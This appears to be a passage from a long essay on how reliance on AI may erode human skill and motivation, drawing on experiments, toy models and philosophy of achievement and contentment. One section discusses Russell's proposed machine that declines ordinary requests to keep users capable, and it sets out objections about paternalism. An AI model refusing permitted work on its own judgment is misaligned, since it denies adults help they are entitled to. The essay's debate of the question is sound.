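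The people who left foliations mostly went on to other mathematics, so they lost only their drive for that subject. Switching subjects is sensible when one exceptional person is working in one area of a discipline, but it would not help against AI systems that work in every branch at once. Whether mathematicians keep going then depends on how much they care about understanding a proof compared with finding it, which probably varies a good deal. Those who mainly want to understand may even benefit, because an AI that can prove a theorem can often explain it too.

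### How closely these cases resemble reliance on AI

Losing a useful role or losing control seems to weaken drive more than losing the need for income or the chance of being the best. The evidence for this ranking is uneven. The income trials are randomised, but their payments were temporary and too small to live on. Marienthal is a single village in a depression, and the best experiments on control used animals in pain. Still, the pattern also fits the Gulf, where the clearest reports of collapsing motivation describe offices where effort changes nothing, rather than citizens who simply have money.

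AI can take away any of these four things without the others. A translator whose clients switch to a machine loses her role and income, as the weavers of Marienthal did, and generous benefits would replace only the income. A manager who must approve an AI's decisions but can never change them keeps his salary and title but loses control. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday loses none of the four, because she chose the destination and can overrule the plan. If drive depends mostly on role and control, how many tasks people hand over should matter less than whether their remaining choices still affect the outcome.

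The passengers in *WALL-E* lost all four before they were born. This is where the comparison with real cases is weakest, because Marienthal's weavers, Lee Sedol and the American recipients all grew up in a world that needed their effort. That history may matter, since Jensen's rats pressed the lever more if they had often pressed it before. Younger citizens of the Gulf states grew up with oil money, but their families still expected them to study, marry well and find a position, and most of them could see foreign workers doing the jobs that had to be done. A generation that had never seen anyone needed would have no such example.

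## How each loss causes the other, and what reverses them

People who stop wanting to do a task practise it less, so their capacity fades. People whose capacity has faded fail more often, lose confidence and may stop trying. If both effects are strong enough, a decline could continue after its original cause is gone.

### Less effort, then less skill

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle experiment, measured how much people worked by themselves when help was readily available. The researchers asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and during the middle phase some people could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. The help came from a simulated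 AI that always gave the right position.

| Price of help in the middle phase | People | Average requests | Gain in correct placements per minute, first phase to last | Seconds per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | 42 | none | 1.95 | 92 |
| 0.18 points | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 |
| 0.1 points | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 |

The people with cheap help ended up about as accurate as the others but slower. The last phase paid a bonus for every solved puzzle, which gave them a reason to keep trying that the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments lacked. With that incentive, slow but accurate work looks more like a result of missed practice than of giving up. However, the difference in improvement between the cheap-help and no-help groups could easily be due to chance.

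The researchers also calculated the share of time each person spent working on each puzzle before first asking for help. An extra minute alone, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests did not predict performance once the researchers controlled for initial ability. Someone who struggles with a puzzle and then asks for three positions may therefore learn more than someone who asks for one immediately.

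Working alone when help is available is a reasonable sign of drive, so of all the AI experiments, this one comes closest to showing that less drive leads to less capacity. It doesn't establish this because people chose how long to work alone, and those who worked alone longest may have learned more for other reasons. The estimate also depends on few people, since all the variation in time spent alone comes from the 49 of 124 participants who asked for help. The other 75 never asked, including 33 of the 82 who could have.

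### Less skill, then less effort

The best description of the opposite effect comes from 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who spent a semester building a web application in teams. Their teachers encouraged them to use AI. For *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) surveyed the students three times and held focus groups with eight of the teams.

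Some students said they had been excited to learn new technologies. But 20 of the 43 had never done any web development, and the first deadlines were tight. Many let AI set up code they couldn't follow. When the code broke, they couldn't tell whether each suggested fix brought them closer to a solution. "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did," one said. Some then asked a different AI model.

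These students then began to lose interest. They said they were ashamed of relying on AI and that their work felt empty and not their own. One said that prompting for four months was "pointless", and another that they "just didn't care". A student who feels this way has little reason to go back and learn how the code works, so the gap in knowledge and the reliance on AI both remain.

In these accounts, the students lacked capacity first and lost drive afterwards. But they had never had the missing skills, so this is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Some also found the project purposeless, which would have discouraged them with or without AI. Cassee and colleagues measured confidence only at the start, so they can't show that a fall in confidence caused the loss of interest. They also chose not to count how many students had each experience.

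Failure can also prompt people to learn. One team accepted whatever the AI wrote until, in a member's words, the approach "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching videos about the framework they were using, and concluded that the AI couldn't use it without more guidance. They already knew how to program, so a few hours of study made a visible difference. People who need years to catch up may respond to failure less constructively.

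### A small model of a point of no return

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when the two effects together would make a loss permanent. Capacity runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.9. Each year it loses a tenth of its value, and it gains 0.1 if people practise. While a machine does the work, nobody practises. Once the machine is gone, people practise only if their capacity is at least 0.5, because below that level they fail too often to think practice worthwhile.

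| Years of relying on the machine | Capacity when it stops | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.53 | People practise and are back at 0.9 after 15 years |
| Six | 0.48 | People don't practise, and capacity is 0.17 ten years later |
| Six, but people practise at any level of capacity | 0.48 | Capacity is back at 0.9 after 16 years |

One more year of reliance turns a slow recovery into a continuing decline. Yet the people in the last two rows have lost the same amount of capacity and differ only in whether low capacity discourages them. If it doesn't, people always recover, and even a society whose capacity had fallen to zero would get back to 0.9 after 22 years of practice.

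The yearly gain of 0.1 depends on people having someone or something to learn from. If the last experts have died and left no usable records, the gain could be close to zero, and capacity would keep falling however hard people tried. The Polar Inuit were in roughly this situation until visitors taught them to build kayaks again.

Outside help can also reverse the decline, and it takes less time if it comes early. If someone makes the discouraged people in the second row practise as soon as the machine stops, their capacity is 0.53 after one year, and they keep practising by themselves. If the help arrives ten years later, they need five years of compulsory practice to reach the same point.

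### Evidence for a tipping point

Krook predicts a tipping point at which AI is so much better than people that relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. People would then hand over their decisions and lose the skill of making them. This tipping point is a change in incentives, not a level of capacity below which people can't recover.

Krook's main support for a point of no return in the loss of skills is an analogy with conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run the affairs of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under her father's control, and Krook suggests that humanity might also need a long time to regain its skills. But Spears toured the world during those years and told the judge that she wanted her life back. She had lost the power to decide while keeping her capacity and drive, so her case illustrates disempowerment well but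 isn't evidence that such a point exists.

*The enrichment paradox* estimates the tipping point using a model in which people delegate more when AI outperforms them and learn more slowly when they have less capability to build on. In simulations, average human capability settles at 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85, but at 0.16 when it is 0.90. The paper compares AI benchmark scores with those of human experts and rates GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in 2025. If the model were right, a collapse in the affected professions should already have begun.

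The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of skill decay but not the threshold. Even the rates are uncertain, because the paper fits each one to a single observed decline. The Norwegian trial did not reproduce one of these declines, the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates. The paper also fits the model to 102 national averages from international mathematics tests, but the driving variable in that fit is internet use, and scores that fall gradually over two decades can't reveal a sudden collapse.

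Its most alarming claim, that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, is based on the argument that learning is extremely slow when almost no capability is left. In the model, learning is that slow only at first, because each bit of recovered capability speeds up further learning. When the researchers cut people's baseline ability to relearn 25-fold, from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took only 2.8 times as long.

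Two other models help to explain how a trap could arise. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) first considers a learner who always hands the same share of tasks to AI. Her skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. In the second model, she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does and less whenever it does worse, and she ends up with either full skill or none. With the paper's standard settings, a learner who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI loses all her skill if she begins by delegating more than a third of her tasks, and reaches full skill if she begins with less. Better AI makes total loss more likely, because a smaller initial share of delegated tasks is enough to cause it.

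Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, add an effect that works against the trap. As more people use AI, their output becomes more alike and therefore less valuable, which makes working without AI more attractive. A society can get stuck only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. In their main example, expert work without AI is worth 1. Most people switch to AI when its basic benefit reaches about 0.93, and they don't switch back until it falls to about 0.33. But their formula implies that the trap disappears if long-term AI users keep at least 73% of full skill.

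In both models people respond to rewards, and they are stuck only while the AI is available. If it is removed altogether, they practise again, and both models assume that practice always works. So neither model can show that a society like the one in *The Machine Stops* would fail to recover after its machine broke down. Showing that requires people who won't practise even when they have no alternative, and the rule about 0.5 adds this behaviour to the small model above.

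Frigerio and colleagues note that experiments on AI have not established whether short-term losses of skill last. The closest thing to an observed threshold comes from stroke patients. Ballester and colleagues describe how patients' use of the weak arm tended to rise over the next year if it worked well enough after treatment, and to fall if it didn't. The small model predicts this pattern, but these patients had brain injuries and a good arm to use instead. Finding out whether people who have lost their AI behave the same way would take years of follow-up.

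### Matching remedies to losses

Required practice protects capacity while the machine still works. If people in the small model do a fifth of the work by hand and gain a fifth as much from it, their capacity falls below 0.5 in the ninth year instead of the sixth. If they do half the work by hand, their capacity never falls below 0.5.

*The enrichment paradox* reports simulations of the same policy with AI capability at 0.90. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305. That is less than a third of the full scale, although the paper describes it as preserving the majority of human capability. Exceeding 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, takes a 40% requirement. Unplanned breakdowns help in the same way. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, capability settles at 0.346 instead of 0.127.

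Remedies for lost drive work by keeping people practising when they are doing badly. In the small model, people who gave up only below 0.3 could rely on the machine for ten years and still recover. Giving people purpose, recognition and control is the most plausible way to keep them practising, since losing a useful role or control over events seems to weaken drive more than losing the need for income. For example, a hospital could let a doctor's own reading of a scan change the diagnosis, and could credit her when she catches the software's mistakes.

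Remedying one loss is not enough if the other remains. People required to practise a task they see no point in will probably stop when the requirement ends, and people who are keen to do it will achieve little without training.

Keeping some experts protects a society even if most people lose the skill, but the average skill level may not show whether those experts remain. Frigerio and colleagues simulated three populations with nearly the same average skill, about 0.6. In one, almost everyone was close to the average. In another, most people had either nearly full skill or almost none, so there were still plenty of potential teachers. This split appears when people rarely switch between working with AI and working without it. It also makes the society less likely to get stuck, though the unskilled group then depends on the skilled group being willing to teach.

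### Designs that researchers have tested

Having the AI withhold answers has the best support. The stronger evidence comes from the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial, and the weaker evidence from people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment who mainly asked for hints. Frigerio and colleagues also cite decision-making experiments in which people learned when the AI explained the considerations and left the decision to them. When it recommended an answer, their immediate decisions improved but they learned less.

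Charging slightly more for help also shows some promise. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people charged only about 1.2 cents more per request made half as many requests and finished the last phase faster than those charged the lower price. But the difference in requests could be due to chance, since a few heavy users can shift the average in groups of about 40. A price also changes only the incentive to ask, so people may return to their old habits once help is free.

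The logic-puzzle researchers suggest that AI systems could require a first attempt, delay their help or reveal only part of an answer. Their results make this plausible, because time spent working alone predicted learning and the number of requests for help didn't. But they didn't assign anyone to make an attempt first, and people forced to wait might not use the time to think.

*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), an essay on the future of research into AI in education, describes two further experiments. Xu and colleagues added prompts that made students reflect on their learning as they used AI, which restored some of the planning and checking students tend to drop when they use ChatGPT. Taub and colleagues (not the stroke researchers) varied how much control students had in an educational game. Students with a moderate amount learned more than those with none or a lot, and they stayed interested.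 This is one of the few results that bear on both capacity and drive.

The evidence for regular periods without AI is weaker than the proposal's popularity suggests. American aviation regulators recommend that pilots fly by hand more often, and *The enrichment paradox* cites this as a precedent, but the paper's figures for the benefit come from simulations. The Norwegian trial suggests that a break from AI does no harm, but it can't show that regular breaks prevent a decline, because the doctors had shown no clear decline.

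Most of these studies measured what people had learned. To find out whether a design protects drive, researchers would also have to let people choose afterwards whether to work alone, and record how many do.

### How students took back their judgment

Several of the Canadian students reversed their reliance on AI during the course. After complaints about the deadlines, their teachers extended the first one and reduced the work required for the second. Halfway through the course, they also gave a lecture and a lab that taught students to research a problem, review the AI's written plan, and only then let it write code in small steps they could check.

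Students told Cassee and colleagues that these changes gave them room to learn. One relied on AI less because the lighter workload left time to research things, and another because of growing confidence with the programming language. They also worked out their own techniques:

- They started a new chat when the AI kept repeating an answer that didn't work.
- They edited its plan before it wrote anything.
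- They asked for small changes that they could test one at a time.
- They asked it to explain what each line of code did.

At least one student seems to have regained drive along with capacity. This student had called the early reliance on AI a "slippery slope" and later described "wanting to write more of the code by my own hands". Recovering judgment doesn't always mean using AI less, though. Another student still relied heavily on it because there was so much to produce, but got better results by giving it narrower problems.

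The project had no comparison group, and its second half also involved reworking code that the students had already written, so they might have improved without the lecture or the extra time. Teachers who want to try the same approach may not be able to identify who needs help from ordinary questionnaires. Almost all the students reported that AI saved time or helped their team reach its goals, and their ratings gave little sign of the shame and indifference that came out in discussion.

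### A machine that declines to help

Russell described to 80,000 Hours a machine that would sometimes refuse to tie its owner's shoelaces. He considers such refusals consistent with his principle that a machine should have no purpose except to satisfy human preferences, because in the long run people don't want to be enfeebled.

One objection is that this is paternalistic. Parents stop tying a child's shoelaces because the child can't yet judge what she will need to know, but an adult who asks for help with a tax return may have reasonably decided never to learn about tax. Krook points out that courts usually treat conservatorship as a last resort, even when the guardian would make better decisions. A machine that decided which skills competent adults must keep would exercise a small part of a guardian's power over a very large number of people.

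Russell could answer that the machine should enforce only limits that people would choose. A student might tell her AI in September to give her only hints until the exam. When it refuses to give her an answer in November, she might be annoyed, but she hasn't been wronged. This works well for someone who still wants to be capable. But Russell's machine learns what people want mainly from their behaviour, and a person who has asked for help with everything for ten years has given it little evidence that she wants to learn. The method is therefore least useful to people who have already lost their drive, unless they set the limits before losing it.

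Users can also switch to a product that refuses fewer requests. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* notes that students who dislike an educational tutor now have immediate access to others. It also predicts, from research on motivation, that restricting students will cause a backlash, and describes detecting outside help as an arms race that technology alone can't win. The people least willing to make an effort would probably be the first to abandon a machine that refuses requests, even though they are the people it was meant to help.

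Schools and employers can avoid this problem where they control the setting, for example by holding exams without AI or testing pilots' manual flying. A law could require every AI product to refuse certain requests, which would make switching harder, but the government would then decide what adults must do for themselves.

*AIED's Unfinished Mission* proposes giving students less reason to have a chatbot do their work. An AI would have the teacher's learning goals, ask a student what interests her, and agree on a task with her. One student might learn to code by designing a puzzle game and another by simulating a sport. Either could still get a chatbot to do the task in seconds. The essay leaves open whether students who help choose a task will persist with it when it gets hard.

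## Whether lost drive is a harm if people are content

Teachers want students to persist because students will need what they learn. If machines did everything well and people were happy to let them, it would be harder to explain why losing the desire to strive was bad. Lost capacity would still be a risk because the machines might stop working. Lost drive may be bad only because it leads to lost capacity, or it may also be bad for other reasons.

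Suppose a woman used to translate novels. Machines now translate them better, and they also grow her food and treat her illnesses. She no longer wants to translate or do anything else difficult. She sees her friends, watches films and sleeps well, and she says she is content.

### Correcting a machine that still works

Contented people may not notice or care when something goes wrong. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that robots and AI could reduce people's ability and willingness to act as responsible moral agents. People would become more like moral patients, beings who can suffer or benefit but don't take charge of their own lives.

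Danaher gives the example of an official whose software advises him to refuse someone welfare because of possible fraud. If he doesn't understand the advice and isn't "inclined or able" to question it, he is little more than a rubber stamp. An official who could spot a mistake but doesn't care to look does the applicant as much harm as one who could never have spotted it.

A society needs capacity in case its machines stop, but it also needs drive to redirect machines that still work but serve goals people no longer share. In *WALL-E*, the autopilot AUTO never breaks down. It keeps following an outdated order not to return to Earth, and the captain overrules it only because he wants to go home.

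A comfortable life is also poor evidence that a machine is reliable. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about an even chance of failing during a 70-year life. But it has a more than 80% chance of running perfectly for the first 20 years, so most people would have little reason to worry until middle age.

Contentment can be part of the problem. Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience in the AI Era Takes Two Forms* warns that AI may help people adapt to their circumstances while weakening the frustration with injustice that would lead them to change those circumstances.

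Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to show that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on AI for motivation and personal decisions. The experiments on AI users don't settle whether they will, since nearly all measured effects within an hour.

Even if Danaher is right about society, the translator may be doing no harm. A society needs enough people who will inspect its machines and object to what they do, but it doesn't need everyone to do so. If enough others do this, her lack of drive harms nobody else. We need a different argument to show that it is bad for her.

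### Whether contentment is enough

If a life goes well whenever it feels good, the translator has lost nothing. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. Most philosophers think life on the machine would lack something. In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka says it would lack a connection to reality, which consists of knowledge and achievement. People on the machine may think they are curing cancer, but their beliefs are false and they accomplish nothing.

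The translator lacks only achievement. She knows that machines do the work, and her friends are real. Much of what people dislike about the experience machine may be the deception, so it is weaker evidence against her life than it first seems. People may also reject the machine because they prefer the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, about half chose to stay.

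Contentment may still be a poor guide to how well a life is going. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which means that his wants have shrunk to fit what he can get, without his choosing or noticing the change. Elster contrasted this with preferences that come from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will still prefer it when she could easily move back, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

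Whether the translator resembles the fox depends on why she stopped. If publishers dropped her and she then decided she had never liked the work, she probably does. If she discovered she would rather spend her afternoons with friends, her change of mind looks more like learning. Elster's contrast can also mislead. Vashti, in *The Machine Stops*, still doesn't want to see the Himalayas when they are outside her window, but her continued lack of interest doesn't show that she has learned anything about them.

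The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. People who live with lasting hardship often learn to be satisfied with very little, so their satisfaction hides how much they lack. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, though he did not believe the widows were healthier.

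A doctor could have examined the widows and found out what was wrong. The translator is healthy and well fed, so an examination wouldn't show that she is deprived. Elster and Sen show only that her contentment doesn't prove that all is well. To show that she is deprived, we would first need a reason to think that striving is good for people.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a standard based on a person's own wishes. He distinguished what people want from what they want to want. One addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, while another is glad to crave it. The translator could likewise be sorry or happy that she no longer wants to work. If she is sorry, her lost drive is a harm by her own standards. The same seems true of the five engineering students who valued learning through effort but used AI in ways they thought conflicted with that value.

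Frankfurt's distinction is less helpful if wishes about wants fade too. The translator might be ashamed of herself in her first idle year and see nothing to be ashamed of by her tenth. The harm would then have disappeared by her own standards, though her drive had not returned. What she wanted before she stopped working may not settle the question, because people's earlier wishes aren't always wiser. A workaholic of 30 might be horrified by the quiet retirement he will love at 70.

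### Effort and achievement

Some philosophers do think that striving is good for people, or at least that success through striving is. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that a life without achievement is impoverished compared with a life that has it. They judge the size of an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, and not by luck
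- how much effort, time or other sacrifice the person put in
- whether the person acted voluntarily

Automation can reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route computed by software no longer plans the route. People who maintain machines make the work possible but don't do it themselves. Even AlphaGo's designers, who had a more creative role, didn't find the moves that beat Lee Sedol.

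In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) replies that automation can also create opportunities for achievement, so people may not have fewer overall. He thinks workers who take orders from AI have mainly lost autonomy.

On this view, lost drive is bad because it deprives people of achievements, so it matters only where there is still something to achieve. If a machine has completely taken over a job, eager and idle workers alike have lost the achievements that went with it. If automation closes off some achievements and opens others, the idle worker will miss new ones that the eager worker could take up.

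Hurka's half of *Games and the Good* includes a simple model that shows what people might lose by delegating. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every smaller goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose the translator finishes a book by completing two parts, and completes each part by translating two chapters. The four chapters are worth 1 unit each, the two parts 3 each and the book 7, for a total of 17.

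If a machine translates the chapters and its work doesn't count as hers, the total falls to 5. If she asks the machine for the whole book, the total is 1. Hurka offers these numbers only as an illustration, and they don't include what she does with the time she saves. If she uses that time to write a novel of her own, she may achieve more than before. Her drive can therefore determine whether she achieves more or less by delegating.

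Even so, the translator may have a good life without achieving much. She can still have pleasure, understanding and love, which Hurka (2019) acknowledges are also good.

### Difficulty that people choose

If machines did all the necessary work, people could still set themselves difficult tasks. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits imagined a utopia where people can have anything they want without effort, and argued that they would spend their time playing games. One of his characters could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

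*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that a life of games and crafts, with no need to earn a living, would be a good one. A blacksmith who no longer has to sell swords can concentrate on making them well. Danaher accepts that winning a game would serve no larger purpose, but points out that the players' skills and friendships would be real. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) also argues that a world without work could help people flourish.

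This view is in some tension with the account of achievement that Danaher wrote with Nyholm. They say that making a task arbitrarily harder doesn't earn a person more praise. Yet all games contain arbitrary obstacles, and they also say that Lee Sedol's victories at Go deserve praise. Perhaps the difference is that the rules of Go create a skill that other people can learn and judge, while someone who digs a garden with a spoon has only made the job slower.

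Erspamer and Ridge also argue that Suits's utopia contradicts his own definition of games. He says that games need inefficiency, but defines inefficiency in a way that makes it impossible in a world without scarcity. This may be a fault in his definition of inefficiency more than in the idea of the utopia, since climbing a mountain would still be harder than flying to the top.

On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher discusses Christopher Yorke's objection that we can't tell what the utopian games would be. Yorke thinks people would tire of noughts and crosses, which has a known solution, and of games of pure chance. With endless time to study chess, they might exhaust that too. Danaher answers that people can enjoy a game until they have exhausted it, and can keep inventing new ones. A machine might also solve a game in a way that no human could understand. People's continued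 interest in chess and Go supports him.

Suits himself doubted that games would be enough. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) explains that his book leaves people with a choice between delusion and oblivion. They may not find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looks for purposes that machines couldn't take over. For example, if a friend wants a present that you made yourself, no machine can make it for you. Making the present also matters to your friend, whereas a round of golf may matter only to you.

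In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) argues that even plentiful alternatives may not make up for lost work, because people's sense of what matters depends on their history. A woman who has built her life around literature, for example, may get little from golf. If Scripter is right, the first people to lose their work may feel a loss that later generations, who never had such work, do not.

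All these proposals assume that people still have drive. A golfer has to want the difficulty, and a friend has to care enough to make the present. Games could replace necessary work for people who enjoy a challenge, but they offer little to the translator, who no longer wants one.

### Losing the capacity to care

Rousse's account of care gives another reason to worry about the translator. He calls enfeeblement existential because people's lives could lose their meaning, not because the species could die out. Some things matter more than others to people who care. If the capacity to care fades, a person may be comfortable and still find nothing worth doing.

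Rousse suggests how AI could weaken each of the four skills that make up caring:

| Skill | What it looks like | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Receptivity | Falling in love before working out whether it is a good idea | A dating app offers a ready-made menu of partners |
| Articulation | Naming "sexual harassment", which helped women organise against it | AI writes people's arguments before they know what is bothering them |
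| Commitment under uncertainty | Martin Luther's "Here I stand" | A system always recommends the option with the least risk |
| Coordination | Making promises to colleagues and repairing trust after breaking one | AI assistants handle the scheduling and the messages |

Rousse says that these skills are "always outstanding", because there is always more to do for something a person cares about. For example, a machine can't complete a friendship for someone the way it can complete a translation, because being a friend is never finished. He wants designers to build AI that helps people work out what matters to them instead of just giving them whatever they ask for.

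He offers an argument for this, but no evidence that people who use such systems come to care less. They might care more, because if machines do the translator's chores, she has more time for her friends, and being a good friend exercises all four skills.

Rousse also says that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business just as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its patients. The world might be better if a cartel's members stopped caring. If losing care is always a harm, then, it must be a harm to the person who loses it. That is plausible, because it is hard to see how someone's life could go well if nothing in it mattered to them. But caring also brings grief and anxiety, and some Stoic and Buddhist teachers would say that people live better when they are less attached to things.

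If caring is a capacity, lost drive is partly a loss of capacity. We can still distinguish losing the capacity to do things from losing the capacity to be motivated to do them.

We also have to test the two capacities differently. We can find out how well the translator would work if she tried. To test her capacity to care, we have to give her things that might matter to her and see whether any of them moves her, because people can't usually start caring just by deciding to.

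Rousse's account also weakens the objection that lost drive is harmless if the person is content. Someone who could still be moved to work but would rather rest has made a choice that others should respect. But if nothing difficult can move her any more, she never really considered the alternative, and her contentment is a weaker reason to leave things as they are.

### The case for rest

Rest is valuable in itself, and people may admire striving only because societies have needed workers. Danaher draws on the philosopher Brian O'Connor, who discusses Immanuel Kant's view that people have a duty not to waste their talents. Bertrand Russell defended leisure because it lets people develop their minds and contribute to civilisation. Danaher points out that this defence still judges leisure by what it produces. O'Connor goes further, defending idleness itself because idle people can live by their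 own choices instead of an employer's demands.

Danaher adds that idleness seems selfish mainly where other people have to make up for it. When a village needs everyone to bring in the harvest, a man who sits in the shade is living off his neighbours, but he takes nothing from them once machines do the work. People might still disapprove of him out of habit long afterwards.

This can't easily explain all our admiration for effort. As Hurka notes, Canada has given hockey players its highest honour and Britain has knighted footballers, although scoring goals meets no practical need. Perhaps people admire athletes because societies taught them to admire hard work in general. But that origin wouldn't make the admiration mistaken. People may have first valued honesty because it made trade easier, but honesty would still be worth having if nobody traded.

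Some defenders of leisure also promise too much. Danaher says people in basic income experiments did not become idle but instead invested in improving themselves and their families. The later American trial did not support the second claim, since recipients mostly used their extra time for leisure. If rest is good in itself, as O'Connor argues, that result needn't be disappointing.

The defence of rest is most convincing for people who still care about something. Danaher hopes that people without jobs would have more time for family and friends, as the translator has. He doesn't recommend the life of Japan's *hikikomori*, the roughly half a million young people who have shut themselves away at home.

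Suppose one of her friends falls ill and wants her company, not a machine's. If she goes, she can still make an effort for someone she loves, even though she has given up translating, and it is hard to see her contentment as a problem. If she sends the machine because going no longer seems worth the trouble, she has lost something important, even if she feels as content as before.
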